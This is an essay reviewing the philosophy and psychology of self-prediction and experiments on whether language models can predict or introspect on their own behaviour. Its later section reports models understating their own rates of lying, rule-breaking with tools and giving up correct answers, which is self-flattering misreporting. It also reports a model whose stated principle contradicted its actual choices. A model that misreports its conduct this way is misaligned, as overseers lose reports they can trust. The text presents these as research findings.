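An agent can predict what it will do by deciding, without simulating itself. A diner who decides to order the soup doesn't run a copy of her own decision process. She goes through the process once, and the result is both her decision and her basis for saying what she will do. She can't know her decision before she makes it, but once she has decided, she can know what she will order, sometimes days in advance.

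Deciding early also avoids planning twice. Suppose the delivery agent gets its eight addresses the evening before. If it runs a copy of its planner that evening to predict its route and then plans again in the morning, it needs about 644,000 steps. If it decides on the route in the evening and keeps to it, it needs 322,000. The planner still does all its work, but the agent knows its first stop a night ahead.

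Gordon's method is closer to self-simulation because it runs the real decision process on an imagined input. It can finish because the imagined situation differs from the present one, just as the string-length program can finish because it calls itself on a shorter string. Someone who tried to imagine her exact present situation, including her attempt to predict herself, would be like program S, although in practice she would probably just decide. Done properly, the method also takes about as much thought as the real choice. People who leave out the hunger, hurry or embarrassment they will feel at the time, to save effort, may get the wrong answer.

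### The thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction

Even if the diner learns what she will order by deciding, she might also have a forecast while still reading the menu. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that she should not. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions of this claim. The weak thesis is that an agent who is choosing doesn't give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis is that it gives them no probabilities at all.

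Levi's argument for the strong thesis concerns bets. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, states it for two unnamed options, but it also works for soup and salad:

1. The diner can order either, and prefers the soup.
2. Suppose she has a probability for ordering the soup, and it matches the price she would pay for a bet on it. If the bet pays $10, for example, a fair price of $7 means 70%.
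3. Once someone offers her the bet, she has four options, because she can combine either dish with taking or refusing the bet.
4. At any price below $10, the best of the four is to take the bet and order the soup. Even at $9.99 she gets the soup and a free cent.
5. Her fair price is therefore the full $10, so she must be certain that she will order the soup.
6. If she is certain that she won't order the salad, the salad isn't really an option for her.
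7. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so the rules of rational choice never exclude anything that an agent could have done.

Levi finds the last step unacceptable, since a theory of choice should sometimes prohibit things people could do. He concludes that the diner shouldn't assign the probability supposed in step 2.

Spohn argues that the odds of such a bet don't matter to the person choosing. Suppose the soup is worth $5 to her and the salad $10. A bet on the soup that costs $18 and pays $20 would bring her a net gain of $2, which isn't enough to make her switch from the salad, so she refuses it. A bet that costs $180 and pays $200 would bring her $20, so she takes it and orders the soup. Both bets have the same odds, corresponding to a probability of 90%, so no single probability explains why she refuses one and accepts the other.

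Rabinowicz objected to Levi that someone willing to take the bet *and* order the soup may not be willing to take the bet if she doubts that she will then order the soup. Levi replied that she chooses both together, so she has no such doubt. This seems right, but it also means that the bet doesn't measure what she expected to do before anyone offered it. She pays $9.99 because she can make herself win, which doesn't show that she had no expectation before the offer.

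Levi's claim is weaker than his slogan suggests. He accepts that an agent can consistently assign probabilities to its options, provided it doesn't use them to calculate the options' value. But he objects that such probabilities would then be useless for deciding. White agrees in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*. Suppose you are wondering whether to get up and judge that you will probably stay in bed. That judgment is no reason to stay in bed. It is no reason to get up either, because if it convinced you to get up, you would no longer think you were likely to stay in bed.

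The philosopher James Joyce also agrees that "I will probably do it, so I should do it" is always bad reasoning, but he sees no need to ban the probabilities. In his version of decision theory, the expected value of an act A is

$$\text{Exp}(A)=\sum_S P(S\,\|\,A)\;u(o[A,S])$$

Here P(S‖A) is the probability of a state S supposing that the agent does A, and u(o[A,S]) is the value of the outcome. The soup is worth 10 when good and 2 when too salty. If it is too salty 30% of the time, its expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. The diner gets this figure whether she thinks she is 5% or 95% likely to order the soup.

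The strong thesis also makes agents lose information for no clear reason. On Monday the diner may estimate from years of lunches that she will order the soup on Friday. Levi allows this because she isn't choosing yet. On Friday she has the same evidence and remembers her estimate, but now she has to give it up. Rabinowicz suggests that a defender of the thesis could divide the mind, leaving the estimate available to the part that forms beliefs but not to the part that chooses. This resembles the program that stored a prediction in a place its choosing part did not read. Dividing the mind avoids the loss of information, but the agent as a whole then predicts itself while it deliberates.

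An agent's conditional probabilities can also commit it to a probability for its own act. Suppose you think you have a 50% chance of arriving at work wet if you walk and a 25% chance if you don't. You also think there is a 75% chance that you walked if you arrive wet, and a 50% chance that you walked if you arrive dry. Rabinowicz shows that four such probabilities give two equations with two unknowns. Here the only solution is a 60% chance that you will walk and a 40% chance that you will arrive wet. You would have to give up at least one of the four probabilities to avoid predicting yourself.

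Alan Hájek rejects the thesis. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, he rebuts arguments for it from agency, betting and decision theory, and suggests several uses for assigning probabilities to one's own options. Yang Liu and Huw Price think much of the dispute is about words. In *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018), they argue that the thesis holds if we define probabilities by betting behavior, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey did, but fails if we trivially extend that definition. Joyce holds that a deliberating agent needn't fit her beliefs about her own act to the evidence she had beforehand. Liu and Price think this is the crowding-out thesis in other words, and trace both to transparency.

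An agent's decision should override a prediction based on her past behavior. If a diner has ordered soup on nine of her last ten visits, then when she opens the menu, 90% is a sensible estimate of the chance that she will order it again. That estimate doesn't settle what she should order, and she should drop it once she has decided on the salad.

### A rebel and a prediction machine

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, the philosopher Amanda Askell argues that if agents are free to choose, it isn't always possible to predict what they will do, even with full information about them and no randomness in how they decide. This claim is weaker than the crowding-out thesis because it allows many self-predictions, but it also covers predictions by other people.

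In Askell's example, a machine predicts what people will do next with 99% accuracy. A test subject called Bob is a rebel. If a prediction gives an act a probability of at least 50%, he doesn't do it, and otherwise he does. The machine predicts Bob well as long as he can't see its predictions. What should it predict if he can? Askell derives a contradiction from three assumptions:

- **Prediction:** a process f accurately predicts the outcome of every process.
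- **Rebellion:** a process g, when it receives a prediction of its own behavior, always does something else.
- **Co-implementation:** someone successfully runs g with f's predictions as its input.

The assumption of Prediction is the easiest to give up, because it requires a predictor that works for everything, which Turing's proof had already ruled out. The machine in the example doesn't meet this standard either, since its record covers only people who haven't seen its predictions.

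It is less clear that Bob can defy a prediction he makes about himself. Askell points out that once Bob forms an intention, he may be unable to avoid knowing what he will do before he does it. In that case he can't defy his own last prediction. If he changes his mind before acting, he has a new intention and a new prediction. He must eventually act on an intention that he doesn't reverse, or never act at all. When someone else makes the prediction, Bob can be free to defy it without always doing so.

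Denying Co-implementation looks like cheating if Bob and the machine are separate, because the machine would have to break down whenever the researchers tried the experiment. Within a single agent, however, the designer decides whether the part that chooses can read the predictions. The chicken rule is designed to let it do so.

The argument is valid but adds little to the diagonal arguments, and Askell doesn't think its conclusion should worry us much. She makes a better point against Joyce. If Bob enjoys surprising people, a prediction about him affects how much he will enjoy each act, so he has a good reason to consider it. The same may be true of someone who enjoys surprising herself.

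### Many predictions that would come true

No prediction that Bob sees can be right. A fatalist agent, which does whatever it predicts, has the opposite problem. Suppose the delivery agent can go to the hospital first, worth 10 points, go to a shop first, worth 6, or drive into the river, worth 0. If it predicts that it will drive into the river, it does. All three predictions are fixed points and equally accurate, so accuracy gives the agent no reason to prefer the hospital.

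A calculator whose task is to output whatever it outputs is like program S, since any number would be correct. If its task is to add 2 and 2, only 4 is correct. Like the calculator that adds, an agent should work out which act is best and then do it. Its answer will then also be a true prediction of what it does.

*On decision-prediction fixed points*, an online discussion, starts from the idea that predicting and deciding become the same thing in an agent that models itself well enough. Modeling all its own thoughts about a choice amounts to making the choice, and an agent that has decided, and acts on its decisions, has predicted its next act. Since there may be many fixed points, where prediction and decision agree, the opening post proposes that the agent's real decision is to pick the best one.

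This works in some cases. Suppose a student will practice the piano every day if she expects to improve, and will give up if she doesn't. Either expectation would come true, and the evidence can't tell her which to adopt, so she may as well adopt the one that leads to playing well. The post also suggests that beliefs are sometimes arbitrary and that people should choose the most productive ones, which is safe only if the belief would make itself true. If the student would give up after a week whatever she expected, expecting to improve wouldn't help her.

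People's predictions about their own behavior do seem to influence it, but only a little. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 published tests of what happens when researchers ask people whether they intend or expect to do something. Asking made the behavior slightly more common, with an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who answered such a question would score higher on the behavior than a random person who didn't about 57% of the time. The real effect may be smaller if researchers didn't publish studies that found no effect.

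The opening post of the online discussion also claims that akrasia (acting against one's own better judgment) shouldn't exist in agents that predict themselves well enough. One commenter replied that people are like two agents sharing a skull, one that writes blog posts and one that likes lying in bed. The writer may predict perfectly that they will both stay in bed and still be unable to prevent it.

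### When one's own decision is poor evidence

White imagines a friend who has just received a large sum of money and says he will probably gamble it away at the racetrack. The friend agrees that he should save it, but says he is only predicting what he will do. Something is wrong with this answer, because the choice is his. But people who know their own weaknesses can't always ignore them.

In White's main example, the best thing you could do on Mother's Day is call your mother and be kind. But your calls usually go badly, and if you called, you would probably say something cruel. An email would be a little cold but harmless. You could resolve now to be kind, but you have good reason to think you would abandon that resolution once she asked about your love life.

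Suppose a kind call is worth 10, an email 4 and a cruel call −20. If the chance of cruelty is 70%, calling has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11, so the email is the better choice. Calling is better only if the chance of cruelty is below 20%. This reasoning is consistent with even the strong form of the crowding-out thesis, because you are deciding whether to call and predicting a different, later choice.

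The philosopher Berislav Marušić calls such reasoning evasive. In his view, someone who predicts from evidence what she should be deciding treats her own conduct as if it weren't up to her. White replies that the prediction implies only that a decision *now* won't settle what she will do. You can expect to say something cruel and still accept that you would be choosing to say it and would be at fault.

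White does think Marušić is right to worry about people using predictions as excuses. For example, Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray a friend's secret eventually. He reasons that if he is going to tell it anyway, he may as well get something out of it, so he tells it today, when it will make him popular. An expected-value calculation could easily support his reasoning.

White's solution is to exclude any reason for a second-best act that also favors it over the best act. Popularity favors telling the secret today over keeping it forever, so Pierre can't use it. Sparing your mother's feelings favors the email over a cruel call but not over a kind one, so you can use it. White acknowledges that the rule doesn't exclude every bad excuse. Patty is trying to quit smoking but keeps an almost full pack, because if she relapses she will have saved $10. Her thrift is compatible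 with quitting for good, so the rule permits it, even though having cigarettes at hand makes a relapse more likely.

In these cases, the agent can tell from its intention what it will do later if nothing interferes, and from its record how often something does. An agent that always carries out its decisions needs only the intention to predict what it will do.

### Flowers, votes and a $5 fee

Most people seem to rely too heavily on their intentions. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked whether people who consider themselves more generous than their peers think too well of themselves or too badly of others. In one study, students predicted whether they and their peers would buy a daffodil in a sale for the American Cancer Society. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives the results with those for voting and cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. The donation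 figures come from Cornell University News Service's *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (2001).

| | Prediction for oneself | Prediction for others | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Vote in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Donate part of a $5 fee | about half | $1.80 | $1.53 |

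In the flower sale, the students' predictions were 40 percentage points too high for themselves and 13 too high for others. Epley and Dunning's last two studies suggest this difference arises partly because people use what they know about how often others do something to predict other people's behavior, but are unwilling to use it to predict their own.

Yes-or-no answers can exaggerate this kind of error. Suppose 83% of the students each had a 52% chance of buying a flower and the rest had no chance. If each student gave the more likely answer, 83% would say yes and about 43% would buy, even though nobody had misjudged their chances. This can't explain the error in predicting donations, since the students predicted an amount. But according to the news release, real donations came to $19.89, so at $1.53 each, only 13 students donated.

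Better evidence comes from a later experiment that Dunning describes, in which a research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces. People said they would be about 90% likely to help, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They expected the share of others who helped to fall from 72% when alone to 50% in a group. The actual share fell from 50% to 23%. People overestimated how many others would help but were about right about how much being in a group would reduce helping, an effect they did not expect in themselves.

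In one of the voting studies, strangers predicted who would vote almost as well as the people themselves did. People's own predictions had a correlation of 0.51 with whether they voted, compared with 0.48 for strangers who had only five pieces of information about them. These correlations measure how well the predictions distinguish one person from another, which people could do well even if everyone is too optimistic. Parents and roommates did better than students themselves at predicting how long the students' romances would last. It is therefore not unusual to predict another person's behavior well, as Lloyd's wife did when she knew what he would order at Josie's.

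No one appears to have published a direct replication of the flower study. People also sometimes predict that they will behave worse than they do. In the experiment reported in *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, people who could cheat on a math task cheated less than other participants predicted they themselves would. Urban's *Published in JESP* (2024), a notice from the Norwegian School of Economics, summarizes two replications by Simen Bø and Hallgeir Sjåstad, with 1,839 and 1,381 participants. Both found the same error, at about 0.7 standard deviations, but it didn't appear with a different test of honesty. Adjusting every self-prediction downwards would therefore make some of them less accurate.

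Dunning advises asking what other people would do in the same situation, or letting someone who knows us a little make the prediction. A student who followed this advice before the flower sale would have started from the 56% she estimated for her peers and changed it only if she had a specific reason. Her best compact self-model would then have been mostly a model of other students. Dunning adds that people do know more than others about their own doubts and anxieties. In the voting study, this form of privileged access gave people almost no advantage in predicting what they would do. Researchers have also looked for privileged access in language models.

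## Tests of self-prediction in language models

Language models are a convenient test case because researchers can compare a model's predictions of its output with its actual output. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by running the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, which is called a pass. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model normally gives the same answer to the same text.

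Researchers can ask a model in one conversation how it would answer a question, then ask it that question in another. The model can't see its prediction in the second conversation, so it can neither defy the prediction nor make it come true. A test of privileged access also needs an outsider with the same evidence about the model, which researchers can create by training a second model on that evidence. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, explain privileged access with the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behavior, while other people have to go by your face or what you tell them.

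### Predicting the second letter of an answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) designed the experiment that much of the later work builds on. They put a prompt such as "Near the summits of Mount" inside a hypothetical question and asked the model for the second character of its answer. If the model would continue with "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". For other prompts, they asked whether the answer would be an even number, or whether the model would choose the option that makes more money. They asked about a property of the answer rather than the answer itself because a model could produce the answer by ignoring the hypothetical and responding to the prompt. The model had to reply without written reasoning, so it couldn't write down "Fuji" and then look at the second character.

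Without training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior from six sets of tasks and tested it on six others. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. To find out whether the improvement required privileged access, they trained other models on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behavior.

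| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicted its own outputs better than the other model predicted them, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. More data probably wouldn't have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The weaker GPT-3.5 had a self-prediction advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

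The models also learned about the probabilities of their other possible answers, although the training examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfect forecast gives "a" a 70% chance of being the second letter of its answer. On one task, the average error in Llama's stated probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points after it was trained to predict itself. The error was 21.3 points for a different model trained to predict Llama.

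### Three ways to get the answer right

Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates itself within a single pass. Earlier layers would work out that the quoted prompt leads to "Fuji", and later layers would pick out the "u". Unlike program S, this process can finish, because the model simulates its response only to the quoted prompt and not to the whole question. It is no shortcut, though, since the model still has to find its answer before picking out the letter.

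If this is how the models do it, they should fail when the answer takes many passes to produce, and the results roughly match. Even after training, GPT-4o did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the third word of its output, and models struggled to name the main character of a story they would write.

This explanation has two main alternatives. The model may look up a stored self-description, such as "I prefer risky options", without computing what it would do in the case at hand. Or it may rely only on general knowledge of how similar models behave, and use no information about itself.

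| Explanation | Test | Expected result if the explanation is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-simulation in one pass | Change the model's answers without retraining its predictions | The predictions follow the new answers |
| Stored self-description | The same | The predictions still fit the old answers |
| General knowledge | Ask another model, or ask about AI systems in general | These predictions are just as good |

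For the test in the first two rows, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own answers and trained it on 1,000 answers by a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This second training included no questions about hypothetical behavior. On new prompts where it had changed the model's answers, the model's predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. This is evidence that the model wasn't relying on a description of itself fixed during the earlier training. It could still have used a stored description, because the second training may have changed that description too.

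### A model is most similar to itself

A weakness of the comparison between models is that a model might predict itself best simply because it is more similar to itself than to any other model. Similarly, an identical twin may predict someone's lunch order better than a stranger could because the twin has similar tastes, without any access to that person's thoughts.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tried to control for this with 21 open models. They used pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. From a model's internal probabilities they computed how strongly it prefers sentence S₁ to sentence S₂:

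$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

They also asked each model questions such as which sentence is better English, and measured how strongly it favored each answer. For every pair of models A and B, they calculated how well A's stated preferences matched B's probabilities. If A has privileged access, its stated preferences should match its own probabilities more closely than the similarity between models would predict.

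Song and colleagues found no such effect. A model's stated preferences did not match its own probabilities significantly better than they matched those of a copy trained from a different random start, or even those of other models in its family. The match was significantly worse only with unrelated models. GPT-4o and Llama 70B, the pair in the table above, are unrelated.

Song and colleagues' result doesn't refute Binder's, because they gave their models no training in self-prediction, and Binder's untrained models also did poorly. Training the second model on the first model's answers should make up for some of the difference between them, but a more convincing test would use two trained models that differ only in their random initialization.

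When a model reports its own temperature, general knowledge can easily be mistaken for self-knowledge. Models tend to report a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) reports that models did no better than chance at identifying their own temperature, and no better than another model judging from the outside.

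*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found an advantage without training. Across four tasks, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). One task was to predict a particular word among the first ten of an answer, and ten models scored between 38% and 60% on it. If many of the correct predictions were of later words, a pass must contain information about more than the next token. This is possible, since *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case in which a model writing a couplet had, by the end of the first line, already represented a candidate rhyme word for the second. But the comparison in *Me, Myself, and π* doesn't remove the effect of similarity, so it is open to the same objection as Binder's.

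In another of their tasks, a model had to predict, without written reasoning, which side of an ethical dilemma it would take after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. In a different model, they found that asking for a prediction made the network spread its attention more widely over the text of the dilemma. The model may simply consider the dilemma more carefully when asked to predict, and so get closer to the answer that reasoning would give.

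### Preferences nobody could guess

One way to exclude general knowledge is to give a model preferences at random. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 choosers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and drew five weights between −100 and +100 for each. A condo's score was the weighted sum

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

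where oᵢ is the value of its ith attribute, such as ceiling height, and ωᵢ is the weight on that attribute. Macbeth always chose the condo with the higher score, and might well prefer low ceilings. The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights.

After this training, the weights that best explained the models' new choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. Plunkett and colleagues then asked the models, in fresh conversations, how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The reported weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights the models were using. The original models, asked the same question, gave weights that correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result.

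Further training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlations for characters whose preferences the researchers had never set, from 0.46 and 0.40 to about 0.70. The highest correlation anyone has found in similar tests on people is about 0.80.

This is good evidence that a model can report facts about its own choices that it never read anywhere, but weaker evidence about how it does so. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training the models to choose by certain weights may also have taught them to report those weights without introspecting. The model would then still have a stored self-description, which it acquired by learning to behave in a certain way.

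Research on broader tendencies supports the same conclusion. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to take risks also described themselves as risk-seeking. It also reports that Bozoukov and colleagues could capture the process behind such self-descriptions with a single vector, a fixed pattern added to the network's internal activity. If one simple change can produce both a tendency and an accurate report of it, the model doesn't have to examine its choices to make that report.

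### Explanations that help others predict

A model may also reveal what it knows about itself by explaining an answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models for decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, together with an explanation. Other models then had to predict the first model's answer for a slightly different patient, with and without reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

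$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, they gain 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

A test for privileged access replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. In all five model families, the model's own explanations were more useful, by 1.7 to 4.3 points.

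The advantage of a model's own explanations is consistent but small. For the Claude models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with other models', so about nine-tenths of the benefit came from having a good explanation, whichever model wrote it. If predictors are already right 70% of the time, three points of gain is about one more correct prediction in 100. Similarity could also account for some of the advantage. Two models may agree about one patient but have different views about heart disease in general, and a model's explanation will reflect its own views.

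Some explanations made prediction worse. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the men and women changed places.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

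Karvonen and colleagues tested whether models can predict what would change their behavior. An automated investigator looked for odd responses and then edited the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers a piece of code would return in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. Researchers can then ask a model whether such an edit would have changed its response and check its answer against the experiment.

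One study trained two models of similar size, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer questions about themselves and about each other. Each version was trained on 23,944 examples. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. No trained model clearly outperformed Claude Opus 4.8, which was given only the conversation text.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a similar comparison in which Llama explained Qwen's behavior and Qwen explained Llama's. Neither model had a consistent advantage in explaining its own behavior, and the explainer's general ability seemed to matter at least as much as whether the behavior was its own.

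Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why Li and colleagues did find privileged access with the same two models on a narrower task. In that task, the prompt contains a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion, and the model has to say whether it would have answered differently without the hint. Binder and colleagues, using different models, found no advantage on tasks with hints. The effect may be fragile, or models may first have to learn the general pattern of a target's behavior before they can benefit from any private information, and learning that pattern takes more data when the tasks are varied.

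The need for self-simulation may be another reason. To know whether renaming "max" would prevent a mistake, a model would have to compute a new response to the edited prompt, and the mistake may come many tokens into it. A model can't normally do that in a single pass. If this explanation is right, models should have an advantage in predicting the second letter of a one-word answer, but little or none in predicting the effect of an edit to the prompt. Results so far roughly fit this pattern.

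### Asking a model what it usually does

In ordinary use, people are more likely to ask a model about its tendencies than about the second letter of its answer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested such self-reports on nine measures of behavior, including lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. Another measure was how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. They measured this rate for each exam subject and checked whether a model could identify the subjects in which it did this more often.

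| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
| --- | --- |
| Description of the situation; model asked about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation; model asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Model's own record in other situations; model asked about itself | 0.19 |
| The same record, read by a different model | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions; model asked about itself | 0.24 |
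| Exact test questions; model asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions; average of what other models said about themselves | 0.35 |
| Average measured behavior of other models | 0.53 |

A correlation of 0.04 means that a model's description of itself barely predicted where it would behave better or worse. Seeing the exact questions helped, but it helped just as much when the model was asked about AI agents in general. The correlation of 0.35 for other models' answers is a little misleading because it uses an average of several answers, which is less noisy than a single answer. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. Their correlation was 0.27 with that model's own behavior and 0.25 with another model's.

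A lack of differences between models does not fully explain these low figures. Much the same exam subjects were hard for all the models, which left little model-specific variation to predict. But in the tests of rule-breaking with tools, nearly all of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model, and self-reports were still poor.

Blandfort and Pawar included larger models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) and found no significant improvement in self-reports over smaller models. Where the larger models did predict themselves better, they also predicted other models better.

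The one reliable effect of asking models about themselves was that, on measures where a high rate is bad, they gave themselves rates about 15 percentage points lower than they gave AI agents in general. The students who overestimated how many of them would buy a daffodil for charity showed a similar bias in their own favor. For both the models and the students, a forecast about others is a better starting point for predicting their own behavior.

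Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation compatible with Binder's results. A model computes its answer to a particular prompt in the pass that produces it, so training can teach it to report a property of that answer. But how often the model gives way across hundreds of conversations is a consequence of the whole network, and no single pass computes it. A model could learn this rate from a record of its own behavior, as the delivery agent learned its habit from a log. Another model could learn as much from the same record, and in this experiment the other model learned more.

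### Training that changes the answer

Training a model to predict itself also changes its behavior. Binder and colleagues noticed a small shift, so they tested each model's predictions against its behavior after training and trained the second model on that same behavior. They also checked whether the advantage in self-prediction arose because training had made the models more predictable, as self-modeling had made the digit-recognizing networks simpler. The advantage remained when they compared prompts on which behavior varied about equally before and after training.

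Blandfort and Pawar found a more serious version of the problem when they trained four models on records of the models' own behavior. Suppose a model abandons correct answers 30% of the time and learns to report 30%. If the training also raises the true rate to 45%, the report is out of date. Researchers could measure again and train the model to report 45%, but this might move the rate again. They would have to repeat the process until they reached a fixed point, where training the model to report a rate leaves it at that rate, and they may never reach one.

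Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about itself, with a penalty for any change in how it responded to ordinary conversation. The penalty kept the model's other behavior almost the same. Its predictions didn't improve, which makes sense if they relied on general patterns and not on privileged access. The method could still be useful, because developers could add self-prediction to a finished model without having to measure its behavior again.

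### Computing with a state and representing it

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection requires second-order computation as well as privileged access. In second-order computation, a system represents something about its own representations, such as "I reached this answer by guessing". The paper compares this to a program that can obtain a description of the values in its memory, whereas an ordinary program only uses those values.

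Self-simulation gives a model privileged access but needs no second-order computation. Suppose a model is asked for the second letter of the answer it would give if asked to name Japan's highest mountain. To answer "u", it has to compute "Fuji" and take the second letter, and it could use the same steps to find the second letter of the mountain's name. It doesn't have to represent "Fuji" as the answer it would give. Accuracy alone can't show whether it does, since a simple alarm triggered by overly strong internal activity could also report "something has altered my state" correctly every time.

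Singh and colleagues applied both conditions to experiments in which a model predicts labels that researchers derived from its internal activity. They found that simple classifiers that saw only the input text predicted some of these labels as well as the model did. When they scrambled the labels used to define the internal pattern, so that the pattern no longer matched the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

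Aoki and colleagues removed such clues from a related test of whether models can *control* their internal activity. The model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and received a score each time, without being told that the score measured a pattern in its activity. The effects were statistically significant in some settings, but they were small and varied between models.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) uses "self-modeling" for a model's predictions of how it would respond to a hypothetical prompt, and reserves "introspection" for access to its current internal states. In Lindsey's view, models predict themselves better than they predict others because they can use their own learned concepts, but this doesn't show that they are aware of their own processing.

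To test for introspection, Lindsey inserted the activity pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, into a model and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They did so before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, so they must have used their internal state.

Singh and colleagues accept that this shows privileged access but doubt that the model recognizes an intervention as such. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when the instructions explained the difference. They may have noticed only that something was unusual. (The Claude models that Lindsey used were not available to Singh and colleagues for this test.)

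Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to self-prediction. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intended when Lindsey had also inserted the pattern for "bread" into its activity earlier in the conversation. Claude apparently compared the word with a trace of what it had been about to say. Such a trace contains information about the next output before that output appears, although here Claude used it only to judge a word already in its reply.

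## What a self-model must deliver to count as self-understanding

An agent can predict itself well without understanding itself. The delivery agent's one-line rule, "I go to the nearest address first", was right on 900 mornings out of 1,000 because the agent chooses the shortest route that meets its deadlines, and that route usually starts at the nearest address. An agent that knew only the rule couldn't explain why it went somewhere else first on the other 100 mornings.

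An agent can also understand itself without being able to predict itself. If it knows that it compares every order in which it could visit its addresses and picks the best one, it knows why it takes the route it does, even though it may not know the route until its planner finishes.

A scientist can get correct predictions from a formula or computer program that she doesn't understand. Philosophers of science have proposed accounts of what she lacks, and these also apply, with some adjustment, to an agent's theory of itself.

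### Seeing what follows without calculating

According to de Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, scientists need theories that are intelligible to them, and which theories are intelligible depends on context and can change over time. *understanding scientific understanding*, a review of a later book by de Regt, quotes the criterion that a theory T is intelligible if scientists can "recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". For example, a physicist who pictures a gas as molecules hitting the walls of a container can see that heating the gas will raise the pressure, without calculating by how much.

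The delivery agent can do the same with a theory of itself. If it knows that it compares every possible delivery order, it can tell that a ninth parcel will make it much slower, without calculating that the number of orders will rise from 40,320 to 362,880. According to the review, the criterion is only a sufficient condition, so an agent that always has to calculate might understand itself in some other way.

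An agent's theory of itself could be false. For De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, the agent could still understand itself, because understanding a phenomenon is the ability to use a theory to predict it. The theory must be intelligible but needn't be true. Philosophers such as Carl Hempel and Wesley Salmon held instead that understanding requires a correct explanation. By their standard, an agent with a false theory of itself doesn't understand itself, however useful the theory is.

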